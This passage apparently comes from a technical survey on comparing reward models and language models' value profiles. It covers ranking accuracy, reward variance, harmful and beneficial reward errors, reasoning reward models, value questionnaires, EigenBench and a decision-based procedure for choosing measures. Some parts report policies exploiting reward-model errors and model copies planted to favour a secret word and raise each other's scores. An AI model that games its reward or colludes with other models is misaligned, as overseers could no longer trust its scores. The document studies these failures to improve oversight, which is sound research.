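A third reward model ranks the ten best answers correctly but puts the other 90 in reverse order, so it agrees with the correct ranking on only 19% of pairs. The table shows the average quality of the answers that each model leads to, compared with 50.5 for a random answer. The last column assumes scores evenly spaced from 0.01 to 1 and the KL-penalised training described earlier, which multiplies the odds of each answer by exp(r/β), with β = 0.02.

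| Error in the ranking | Agreement with correct ranking | Quality, best of 64 | Quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| Worst answer on top | 98% | 52.5 | 60.1 |
| Lower 90 reversed | 19% | 98.8 | 97.9 |

So the agreement scores miss a serious difference and greatly exaggerate one that doesn't matter. A developer who picked whichever of the two flawed models agreed more with the correct ranking would pick the wrong one.

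*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for training. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exponential weighting makes mistakes among high-scoring answers matter far more than mistakes lower down. The paper also proves that the KL divergence from the starting policy is the same whichever answers get the high scores. A policy trained on a ranking that puts the worst answer first drifts exactly as far as one trained on the correct ranking, so a developer can't detect the error by monitoring drift.

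The idea has also been applied to reward models that grade answers against a written list of criteria. Refining the criteria to separate two answers from a strong model, rather than two from a weaker model, raised the trained policy's win rate against a fixed opponent from 33.5% to 36.8% on general prompts and from 22.4% to 26.5% on medical ones.

### How often errors reach the top

The worst-on-top model is an artificial case, since a real reward model that makes such a bad mistake will probably make others too. Gui and colleagues looked for such errors in public data covering 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task pairs, all involving writing code, the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer. With one reward model, Starling-7B, choosing the top-scoring program out of 32 instead of a random one lowered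 the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points.

Gui and colleagues also tested whether a measure of quality at the top could predict where a limit on N would help. It could, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but ordinary ranking accuracy did nearly as well, at 0.97. This is good evidence that ranking accuracy usually gives some warning of problems at the top.

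It is weaker evidence about rare errors, because an error confined to the top 0.1% of scores can affect the result about 3% of the time with 32 answers, but 63% of the time with 1,000. The tasks also had answers that a program could check, and we don't know whether errors among the highest scores are equally rare in tasks like judging whether advice is manipulative.

Reward models with similar accuracy may also fail at very different values of N. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct and wrong answers whose scores follow two bell curves. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, best-of-N selection improves at first and then gets worse, because the luckiest wrong answers overtake the best correct ones. The turning point is roughly

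N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w their standard deviations. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, the reward model ranks 73% of pairs correctly and the turning point is around 260 answers. If it is 1.5, accuracy is still 71%, but the turning point is around 7. The formula is a crude approximation for such small numbers, though the contrast between the two cases is real.

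A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of how well it selects from a moderate number of answers. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2.

### Accurate models that teach slowly

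The same benchmark is a much poorer guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Whether the reward model and the policy had started from the same model mattered more. When they had not, results dropped sharply, and some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped at all. Results also suffered when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, rather than use the finished reward model.

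*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why accuracy isn't enough. Reinforcement learning usually uses *policy gradient*, in which the policy generates answers and each update makes those with above-average scores more likely. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, none is far above average, so the updates are tiny. For example, two reward models might both rank a pair of equally likely answers correctly, but one scores them 0.50 and 0.51 while the other scores them 0 and 1. The first model's initial push towards the better answer is only a hundredth as strong as the second's.

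The relevant quantity is the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to achieve a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the average variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can have low variance, if it gives nearly equal scores to all the likely answers and uses the rest of its range for answers that the policy almost never gives.

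To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several reward functions, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. They built one of the reward functions from the true reward by shrinking the gaps between answers without changing their order, so its accuracy was 100% but its variance was only 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had accuracies of 59% to 66% on the policy's own answers and variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Training with the perfectly accurate reward function raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the ordinary reward models even worked better than the true reward.

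After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.51 with accuracy on a standard set of answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These figures come from a few reward functions, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not be typical. The theory also implies that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's likely answers well and another's poorly. Experiments with publicly available reward models confirmed this.

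Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that high variance in scores is useful only if it comes from differences in quality. They asked reward models to score answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One popular model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who did not win a title there that year, got −18.8. Training on these scores would teach a policy to prefer famous names, even when both answers are correct.

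Accuracy benchmarks mostly don't detect this because they are built on the assumption that one answer is always better. Viswanathan and colleagues split accuracy into *discriminative ability*, the probability of scoring a better answer higher, and *specificity*, the probability of scoring equally good answers the same. If scores within 3 points of each other count as the same, the model above has a discriminative ability of 83% on the Wimbledon answers but a specificity of only 25%. A comparison between two reward models has the opposite problem. If one prefers Djokovic and the other prefers Farah, the comparison counts a disagreement, even though the difference doesn't matter to anyone who only wants a correct answer.

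Their remedy is to group a reward model's scores into a few levels and treat answers in the same level as tied. In their most realistic training experiments, grouping was never significantly worse than using the raw scores and was often much better. Ignoring small gaps between scores can therefore improve a reward model if those gaps are mostly noise.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and argue that some wrong scores help. Their theory concerns a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number, or *logit*, for each answer, and gives an answer a higher probability the higher its logit. Under policy gradient, the logit of answer y changes at the rate

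π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its score, and V the policy's average score. An answer gains ground quickly only if it is both above average and already fairly likely.

A policy might give the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time, and each of 79 bad ones 1% of the time. If their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, the average reward is −0.62. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre answer's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. The best answer's probability falls at first. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best answer is so rare that its probability rises only slowly. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be made as long as we like by making the best answer rare enough at the start.

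If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the best answer is above it. The policy then moves directly towards the best answer. This is a *beneficial* error, although it lowers ranking accuracy by adding 79 mistakes, one for each bad answer that should have ranked below the mediocre one.

*Benign* errors hardly affect training. One example is a wrong score that stays below the policy's average score, since the policy moves away from that answer anyway (unless it was the best answer). Another is a wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never gives, because the factor π(y) is then nearly zero.

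*Harmful* errors include the familiar case where a bad answer scores higher than the best one, so the policy learns to produce it. The formula also shows a less obvious case, where a bad answer with a middling score can trap the policy for a long time, as the mediocre answer did, even though the best answer still scores highest.

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to forgive errors that are probably benign. Their *harm-aware accuracy* is the share of comparisons in which

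max r(x, y⁻) < max{ r(x, y⁺), V(x) },

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, the maximum on the left covers all the rejected answers y⁻, and V(x) is the average score of the policy's own answers to the prompt. Ordinary ranking accuracy is the same without V(x). Suppose the preferred answer scores −2 and the rejected one −1. Ordinary accuracy counts an error in any case. Harm-aware accuracy counts one if the policy's average is −1.5, but not if it is 0, because training would then push both answers down.

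They trained four language models, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, on each of 13 reward models. They then checked how well a reward model's accuracy predicted the gain in true reward, again using ArmoRM as a proxy for true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy they tried and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently improve the prediction.

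A correlation below 0.4 means that accuracy accounts for less than a sixth of the variation in how the reward models rank by training gain. Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward, and that benchmarks often lack the relevant prompts and answers. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains much less well than accuracy on examples from the training set, so better-chosen comparisons may partly improve the prediction. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, reports a significantly higher correlation with both selection and training results than other benchmarks.

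### Training speed and the final policy

These results challenge EPIC and STARC as well as ranking accuracy. Both distances ignore changes that preserve the policy ordering and count changes that alter it. Shang and colleagues object that the policy ordering is of little use for predicting how training by policy gradient will go. The low score for the mediocre answer alters the ordering but speeds up training. Dividing every score by 100 preserves the ordering but can make training very slow if nothing in the algorithm compensates.

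However, one of the examples against ranking accuracy does not count against these distances. The perfectly accurate reward function with shrunken gaps preserves the ranking of single answers but not of all policies, since a policy may mix answers. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and shrunken scores of 0, 0.98 and 1. A policy that always gives the middle answer is as good as one that alternates between the best and the worst, but it looks much better under the shrunken scores. STARC would register this difference between the two reward functions, and pairwise agreement would not.

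The best reply to the broader objection is to distinguish how fast a policy improves from where it ends up, as with shaped rewards. In the example with the mediocre answer, the true reward and the flawed one have the same best answer, but the policy reaches it sooner with the flawed one. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, the less accurate reward models raised the true reward faster at first. With longer training, however, the true reward stopped rising sooner under these models and sometimes fell, because the policy had begun to exploit their errors. Someone who wants to know what could happen if a system optimises the reward function very hard needs a measure that concerns the end point, and STARC's guarantee on regret serves that purpose.

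The reply has limits, because real training stops long before the end point. Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly run only a few epochs. Shang and colleagues also prove that the policy may never reach the best answer when raising the probability of a mediocre answer directly lowers that of the best one. In that case, a reward function's harmless optimum gives little assurance about the trained policy.

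But an error that helps training can also be dangerous later. Suppose the best answer to a medical question is the right diagnosis, the mediocre one is advice to see a doctor, and the bad ones are confident wrong guesses. Scoring the mediocre answer as low as the guesses helps a capable policy learn the diagnosis. But when the policy can't work out the answer, the same scores reward a wrong guess as much as advice to see a doctor. A measure based only on training gains would not detect this problem if the policy could learn to answer all the training questions.

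### Judging the reasons as well as the verdict

Some newer reward models are language models that write an explanation before they say which answer is better, so researchers can check whether two models that agree on a verdict agree for the same reasons. In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026), a user writes that a presentation went terribly, and one answer is sympathetic while the other is cold and clinical. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but gives the bulleted list as its reason.

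Lai and colleagues compared two such reward models with nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.1%, 87.9%, 65.2% | 74.7%, 88.5%, 65.1% |
| Right verdicts with wrong reasons | 40.0%, 20.1%, 36.9% | 59.0%, 36.7%, 62.4% |

When each reward model was used to train the same language model, the reward rose steadily in both cases. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. This is probably because a preference for bulleted lists doesn't lower a reward model's score on a benchmark where the better answer happens to have one, but a policy in training can learn to produce lists without the sympathy that made that answer better.

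The second row shows what Lai and colleagues call *spurious correctness*, the share of right verdicts that came with wrong reasons. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the explanations matched them. Its own rates were the lowest, at 1.6% to 5.6%, probably in part because its judgements were biased towards its own way of reasoning. This bias is less of a concern when comparing Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, but two reward models are too few to establish that reasons caused the difference.

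Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split each person's written reasons for a preference into separate points and counted how many of them a model's explanation contained. In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second of two sets, partly because the first left out the name and was too long. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second set, but o3 gave three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini gave none and praised the emojis. Over the whole benchmark the two models had similar accuracy, yet o3-mini's explanations matched human reasons only about half as often as o3's. Even the best of the 19 models matched only around 40% of the human points.

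Training a reward model on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. The share of human points it matched fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its explanations that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for right verdicts with matching reasons, it matched 37% of the human points. A language model trained with this reward model scored 69.1% on a creative writing test, and one trained with the verdict-only version scored 62.0%. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

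Two reward models that give the same verdict for different reasons are likely to disagree on answers that separate those reasons, such as a sympathetic reply without a list. Comparing reasons can therefore reveal differences that the benchmark's pairs don't cover. But a model may write its explanation to justify a verdict it reached for other reasons. A developer can test this by removing only the list from the better answer and checking whether the verdict changes.

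## Value profiles elicited from language models

A chatbot doesn't score each possible answer as a reward model does, so researchers usually study its values by asking it questions. They give it questionnaire items or scenarios, code each answer as support for certain named values, and combine the codes into a *value profile*, a list of scores or ranks for those values. They can then compute a distance between two models' profiles. A difference between the models' answers won't affect this distance if the answers get the same code or if the distance formula cancels the difference out.

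### Questionnaires about ten values

Many of these profiles use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten basic human values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as power and universalism, on opposite sides. In one of his questionnaires, each item describes a person, for example someone who finds it important to look after the people close to them. Respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble that person, and the score for each value combines the ratings of several items.

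Averaging items hides differences within a value. Universalism covers both the welfare of all people and the protection of nature. If there are equally many items about each, a model that rates the items about people 6 and the items about nature 2 gets the same average as a model that does the reverse.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 language models and converted the answers into scores on the ten values. They scored about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey in the same way. The closed commercial models they list had an average straight-line distance of 0.98 from the average human profile, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a distance of 1.51. The human benchmark was 0.53.

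Two models can be about equally far from the average person and still have different values from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.2 3B are almost equally far from the human average, at 0.64 and 0.68, but Claude scores highest on stimulation, achievement and conformity, while Llama scores highest on achievement, benevolence and hedonism.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also compared the spread of answers. In 11 of 21 representative models, the spread was smaller than in any national group of people, which they take as a sign that models have an unusually narrow core of values. The comparison seems unfair because the human figure measures differences between people, while the model figure measures variation in a single model's answers. If one person took the survey many times, their answers would probably also vary less than those of a whole country.

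### Forced rankings

A model that agrees with almost every statement gets high scores for all ten values. A *Q-sort* prevents this by making respondents rank the statements against each other. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, gave 35 people and 12 language models the same 140 moral statements to sort into nine columns of fixed size, with room for only eight statements in the top column and eight in the bottom one.

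The fixed columns also hide real differences in how strongly models endorse the statements overall. Two models may rank the statements identically even if one considers the lowest eight fairly important and the other rejects them. The choice of statements can hide differences too. Of the 140 statements, 42 concern justice and the welfare of all people, but only two concern dominance over others and none concern control of resources. Two models with very different attitudes to power could therefore produce nearly the same Q-sort.

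Zheng and colleagues mainly use a more complicated score than the simplest option, which would be to correlate two models' average rankings. They ran each model ten times at each of two randomness settings and used principal component analysis to find which statements moved up and down together between runs. They then compared this pattern with three typical human rankings. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, so the score compares the model's fluctuations between runs, rather than its average ranking, with actual human priorities.

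A model whose rankings don't fluctuate therefore has no score. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each gave the same ranking every time, so their similarity to humans is undefined, and would be even if their ranking matched a human one exactly. Across the models, one version of the score correlated at −0.41 with the similarity between a model's average ranking and the best-matching human ranking. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the score contains information that average rankings lack. That may be true, but a developer who wants to know whether two models have the same priorities needs the average rankings.

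### Values that rise and fall together

The same problem is easier to see in *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026), which tests whether language models can imitate a human population. The researchers told a model to imagine being a person who greatly values power, for example, and then gave it Schwartz's questionnaire. They did this for all ten values, running each prompt 100 times, and mixed the results into a simulated population.

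Their similarity score has three steps:

1. Compute the correlation between every two values across the population. For values j and k, this is the average of (vⱼ − v̄ⱼ)(vₖ − v̄ₖ), divided by the standard deviations of both.
2. Draw a map with ten points, in which highly correlated values are close together.
3. Fit the map onto the corresponding human map by Procrustes analysis, which here may shift, rotate and resize it, and subtract the remaining error from 1.

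The first step subtracts each value's average, v̄, so the score doesn't depend on how highly the population rates any value. Suppose half the members of one population rate benevolence 5 and power 2, while the other half rate them 6 and 1. In a second population, half rate benevolence 1 and power 6, and the other half rate them 2 and 5. The correlation between benevolence and power is −1 in both populations, although the first rates benevolence far above power and the second does the opposite. If the other eight values vary in the same way in both, the two maps are identical and the similarity is 1. An appendix describes a variant that correlates the two tables of correlations directly, which also ignores these averages.

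This invariance suits the paper's purpose, because Schwartz's theory is about which values go together, and populations that fit it may still have different priorities. But the score fails the refinement test for anyone who wants to know which of two conflicting values a model will favour. Comparing the averages as well would fix this.

The score also gives little information about behaviour. With the same method of mixing the population, Llama-3-8B scored 82.5 out of 100 and GPT-OSS-120B 80.3. Yehudai and colleagues checked whether the models reproduced human links between values and behaviour. For behaviour such as helping and sharing, the correlation with the human pattern was −0.04 for Llama and 0.44 for GPT-OSS.

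### Models that judge each other

Questionnaires rely on what a model reports about itself. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) instead has models judge each other's answers. Two models answer the same question, often one taken from Reddit, and are not told that their answers will be judged. A third model is given a written list of criteria, called a constitution, and decides which answer fits it better. One constitution describes universal kindness.

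From many such verdicts, the method estimates T_ij, how often judge i would pick model j's answer as the best. It then finds scores t that satisfy

t_j = Σᵢ tᵢ T_ij,

so the verdicts of high-scoring models count for more. Suppose there are two models. The first picks its own answer 60% of the time, and the second picks its own 70% of the time. If both judges counted equally, the scores would be 0.45 and 0.55. The equation gives 0.43 and 0.57, because the second model's verdicts have more weight.

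This weighting assumes that a model that behaves more kindly also judges kindness better. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for other traits, such as plain speaking. The weighting also lets models with a shared quirk raise each other's scores. When the researchers added copies of a model instructed to use a secret word and to favour answers containing it, the copies' scores rose rapidly with their number.

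The final score averages over scenarios, criteria and judges, so it can hide rare cruelty. Chang and colleagues say that they measure average behaviour, not the worst case. The average also depends on the choice of scenarios. In the table, a kindness score of 1500 means an equal share of the total.

| Source of scenarios | Claude 4 Sonnet | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit questions | 1530 | 1468 |
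| Dilemmas about AI risk | 1538 | 1493 |
| Volunteers' requests to a chatbot | 1460 | 1559 |

Claude is well ahead of Grok in kindness on the Reddit questions, while Grok leads by a wider margin on the chatbot requests. Pooling all three sets would hide this difference and make the two models look about equally kind.

### Utilities fitted to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues fit utilities to a model's choices between pairs of described outcomes. The more consistently the model chooses one outcome over another, the larger the gap between their utilities. They found that such utilities fit the choices of larger models better.

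Fitting utilities can make an inconsistent model look indifferent. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90% of the time. By symmetry, the best-fitting utilities for the three outcomes are equal, as they would be for a model that chooses at random. Averaging over the order of the options has a similar effect, since a model that always picks the first option will appear to pick each outcome half the time. Anyone comparing fitted utilities should therefore also compare how well they predict each model's choices.

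The paper compares models using cosine similarity, which depends on the utilities' arbitrary zero point. For example, if two models assign utilities (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) to the same three outcomes, their cosine is 0.2. Adding 10 to every number raises it to 0.99, although the models still rank the outcomes in opposite orders. If we first subtract each list's own average, the cosine is −1, as it should be.

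### Deep values and surface preferences

Two models can also make the same choices because they respond to the same superficial feature. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates such features from values in two stages. A model first sees a series of choices by a user who, for example, always chooses an AI assistant that avoids harm and gives frequent feedback over one that corrects past errors and gives little feedback. Either the value or the amount of feedback could explain every choice. The model then predicts whether the user would choose an assistant that avoids harm but gives little feedback, or one that corrects past errors and gives frequent feedback.

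The nine models in the study followed the value in only 30% of these predictions, and each did so significantly less than half the time. Showing them more examples made almost no difference. Explicitly telling them to follow the user's underlying values raised the figure to 33%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25%.

The examples fit both explanations equally well, so a model that follows the surface feature isn't making a logical error. Ashkinaze and colleagues also accept that following the value isn't always reasonable. The result with the explicit instruction is more troubling, because that instruction makes clear what the model should do. In both cases, the benchmark tests how models infer a user's values, which may have little to do with the values that guide the models' own behaviour.

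Pairs of models gave the same prediction 74% of the time on average, with 76.8% agreement between models from the same developer and 72.2% between the others. These percentages are not adjusted for chance agreement. Two models that each independently follow the surface feature 70% of the time would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions, which means that much of the agreement reflects only that all the models lean the same way.

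The same correction reduces the difference between same-developer pairs of models and other pairs. When calculated from each model's own rate, chance agreement is about 60% for same-developer pairs and 57% for the others. More than half of the 4.6-percentage-point gap could therefore arise because models from one developer follow surface features about equally often, without any similarity in how they treat particular values.

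### Which variation to average away

Averaging a model's answers over repeated runs is safe if the goal is to measure what the model usually says. It is less clear what to do when the answers change with the wording, the length of the answer or the situation.

Rewording the instructions can change a model's value profile a great deal, even though wording seems like the best candidate for averaging because paraphrases have the same meaning. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the instructions for the Q-sort, GPT-5.1's average rankings under the two wordings had a correlation of only 0.10 at the lowest randomness setting. Each average came from three runs. Single runs with the same wording had a correlation of 0.48, so three-run averages should have a correlation of about 0.74 if the wording made no difference. Averaging over both wordings would produce a ranking that the model doesn't give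 under either one.

High stability doesn't prove that a measurement is good either. The two Qwen models' perfectly stable rankings could reflect firm priorities, but a model that copied a list in the order given would be just as stable.

Answer length is harder to ignore, because some systems give one-word verdicts while others write long answers. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that five small models expressed in short and long answers. For short answers, they gave each model 1,360 everyday dilemmas and inferred its values from the actions it chose. For long answers, they asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with the most important first, and scored each value by how early it appeared. The two sets of scores correlated only weakly. Scores from 5 arguments also differed from those from 10 or 20.

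Part of the mismatch may come from how choices are coded. Choosing to tell a friend the truth counts in favour of every value listed for that action, including honesty, courage and empathy, whereas the order of arguments can separate these values. Nair and Wang reduce the problem by estimating a separate strength for each value from many dilemmas, but the two methods still measure somewhat different things. A comparison of two models should at least use answers of the same length.

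Context needs even more care, because a model's value priorities can change between a questionnaire and a concrete conflict. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, compared ten models' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire with their answers to conflicts such as a government plan for mass surveillance, which sets security against self-direction. In the conflicts, benevolence and tradition gained priority in all ten models, while conformity and power lost priority in nine. These shifts are relative. The researchers subtracted each model's average score to remove differences in style, so a model that supports all ten values strongly would look the same as one that supports them all weakly.

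The gap between what models say about themselves and how they act can even reverse their ranking. When Chang and colleagues asked eight models to rate their own kindness from 1 to 7, Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score and Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest. But when the models' answers were judged, Claude came third and Grok sixth. Averaging self-ratings with judged behaviour would mix two different quantities, and a developer may want to know the gap between them.

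### Noise or no single set of values

One interpretation of this instability is that a model has fairly stable values and the tests measure them badly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues defend a version of this view, in which answers fluctuate around a stable centre. Part of their evidence is that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often give the same wrong answer when asked to predict emojis, which is a weak basis for conclusions about values. EigenBench provides better evidence that some differences between models persist when their personas change. Chang and colleagues gave five models five different personas and found that 21% of the variance in kindness scores came from the underlying model.

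The other interpretation, held by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, is that a model has no single set of values to measure, only different priorities in different contexts. They asked models to argue for a value, argue against it or answer neutrally, and support for the value followed the instruction in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can argue for a position on request without changing its priorities. The shift between questionnaire and conflict is more persuasive, because nobody told the models to change their answers.

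Repetition can help distinguish the two. Averaging more runs reduces random noise. All ten models shifted towards benevolence and tradition, which noise alone is very unlikely to cause, though a bias in the questionnaire or in the choice of conflicts could. Even Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that the situation in the prompt and the use of step-by-step reasoning helped to predict a model's scores. Their equations accounted for about 60% of the variation on average.

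So at least some of the instability is systematic, and a developer can capture it in a similarity measure by comparing two models separately in each context. Suppose one model rates security 1 point above self-direction in questionnaires and 1 point below it in real conflicts, while another rates the two values equally in both. Averaging each model's scores over the two contexts before comparing the models gives a difference of 0, while comparing them in each context and then averaging the sizes of the differences gives 1.

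## Choosing what to ignore from the safety decision

Whether to average a model's answers over questionnaires and real conflicts depends on what the developer will do with the result. The same goes for ignoring scale, shaping, rotation or wording. The refinement test shows whether a given measure is safe for a given use, and we can also work backwards from the use to the measure:

1. Name the decision, for example "train a policy on this reward model until its score stops rising".
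2. Write down what the result of the decision depends on. Here it is mostly which answers score highest.
3. List the changes that leave this untouched, such as adding a constant to every score for one prompt.
4. Choose a measure that ignores nothing outside the list and as much of the list as possible. Ignoring more than the list leads to missed differences, and ignoring less leads to false alarms.
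5. Try the measure on *planted pairs*, which are systems that somebody has built to differ in a known way. Some pairs should differ only harmlessly and others only dangerously, and every dangerous pair should score as further apart than every harmless one.

The last step is necessary because a measure can have the right invariances in theory and still fail in practice. Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with another measure, NPEC, which searches for the rescaled or shaped version of one reward function that is nearest to the other. In theory, NPEC ignores the same changes as EPIC, but the search is approximate. For two equivalent reward functions in a task where the agent moves along a line, NPEC gave a distance of 0.58 instead of 0. Its results also depended heavily on the samples used. In PointMaze, when the samples came from random movement, NPEC placed one of the bad AIRL rewards 96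 times as far from the true reward as the reward learned from comparisons. When the samples came from an expert, it placed the bad reward only twice as far away.

Tests of this kind already exist for network activations, such as Ding and colleagues' deletion experiment. *ReSi* includes tests that score a measure by how often it puts networks in the order their construction implies.

### What each use tolerates

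For reward functions, much of the work in steps 2 and 3 is already done. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse and colleagues, catalogues which changes to a reward function make no difference for different uses. The last row of the table comes from a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell.

| Use of the reward function | Changes it tolerates |
|---|---|
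| Computing an optimal policy in one environment | Any change that leaves the same actions best in every state, including scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Computing an entropy-regularised policy in one environment | Shaping and S′-redistribution, but not scaling |
| Ranking whole paths | Scaling, shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, any reward for steps the agent can never reach, and sometimes more |
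| Choosing between gambles on whole paths | Scaling, shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and any reward for steps the agent can never reach |
| Computing an optimal policy under any dynamics | Scaling and shaping |

The first row is very permissive. If the best action in a state is worth 10, the value of another action can fall from 9 to −1,000 without changing the optimal policy. This is fine for a planner that always finds the best action, but Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often fails to find it. They suggest preserving the ordering of all policies instead, which rules out such changes.

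The restriction on starting states matters when someone compares paths that start in different rooms, because shaping could change their ranking. It doesn't affect the agent's own policy.

Whatever the measure is used for, it can ignore fewer differences when the dynamics change, because a change to the reward must then be harmless in every environment at once. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes, each with its own reward. In one environment, a change is harmless if it preserves the average of the three rewards, weighted by the odds, so we can choose two of them freely and adjust the third. A second environment with different odds adds another average to preserve, which leaves one free choice, and a third environment usually leaves none. This is why two reward functions can agree completely in training and differ without limit in deployment, as the transfer theorem showed. The measure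 can still ignore scaling and shaping because they are harmless whatever the odds.

### Six decisions

The procedure gives different answers for different decisions. For each decision, the table lists one difference that is safe to ignore and one that isn't.

| Decision | Safe to ignore | Unsafe to ignore | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising a learned reward hard in a known environment | S′-redistribution | Where in the ranking an error falls | Regret, with STARC for a first selection |
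| Deploying a learned reward in a new environment | Potential shaping | S′-redistribution | EPIC with broad coverage |
| Checking that an updated or distilled model kept its values | Wording | The kind of situation in which a change appears | Differences in coded decisions, separately for each kind of situation |
| Choosing a second AI to check the first | Agreement on correct answers | Whether errors coincide | CAPA, computed on planted failures |
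| Predicting cooperation between similar agents | Shared knowledge and style | How each agent responds to the other's likeness | Choices across many versions of the game |
| Combining several systems' values | Potential shaping | Scale | Distance between canonicalised rewards in a common unit |

### Heavy optimisation in a known environment

The reward model that ranks the worst answer first shows why it matters to name the safety decision before choosing which differences to ignore. Suppose the correct scores for 100 answers run from 1 to 100, and this model raises the worst answer's score from 1 to 101. A second flawed model only swaps the scores of the two best answers.

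| Score | Worst answer on top | Best two swapped | Decision it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 98% | 99.98% | Choosing between two random answers when all errors cost the same |
| Correlation | 0.94 | 0.99999 | Estimating the quality of ordinary answers |
| Pearson distance | 0.17 | 0.002 | Sorting many reward models into rough groups before a closer check |
| Total variation after full optimisation | 1 | 1 | Predicting whether users will get a different answer |
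| Regret after full optimisation | 100% | 1% | Approving heavy optimisation |

A fully optimised policy always gives the top-scoring answer. Both flawed models change which answer that is, so in each case the old and new policies never give the same answer and the total variation between them is 1. Only regret distinguishes the first model's disastrous change from the second's, which gives users the second-best answer at almost no loss.

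The amount of optimisation also matters, so the description of the decision should include it. The section on reward models used milder training, with scores spaced evenly from 0.01 to 1 and β = 0.02. Under that training, the total variation for the first flawed model is 0.39 instead of 1, and the trained policy gives the worst answer 39% of the time.

STARC doesn't solve this problem by itself. For a single choice among 100 answers, its usual straight-line version, halved to run from 0 to 1, equals the Pearson distance, 0.17. The guarantee Skalse and colleagues prove still holds, because it only limits regret to some constant times the distance, and here that constant must be at least 5.8. But a developer who saw only the 0.17 would probably approve the model.

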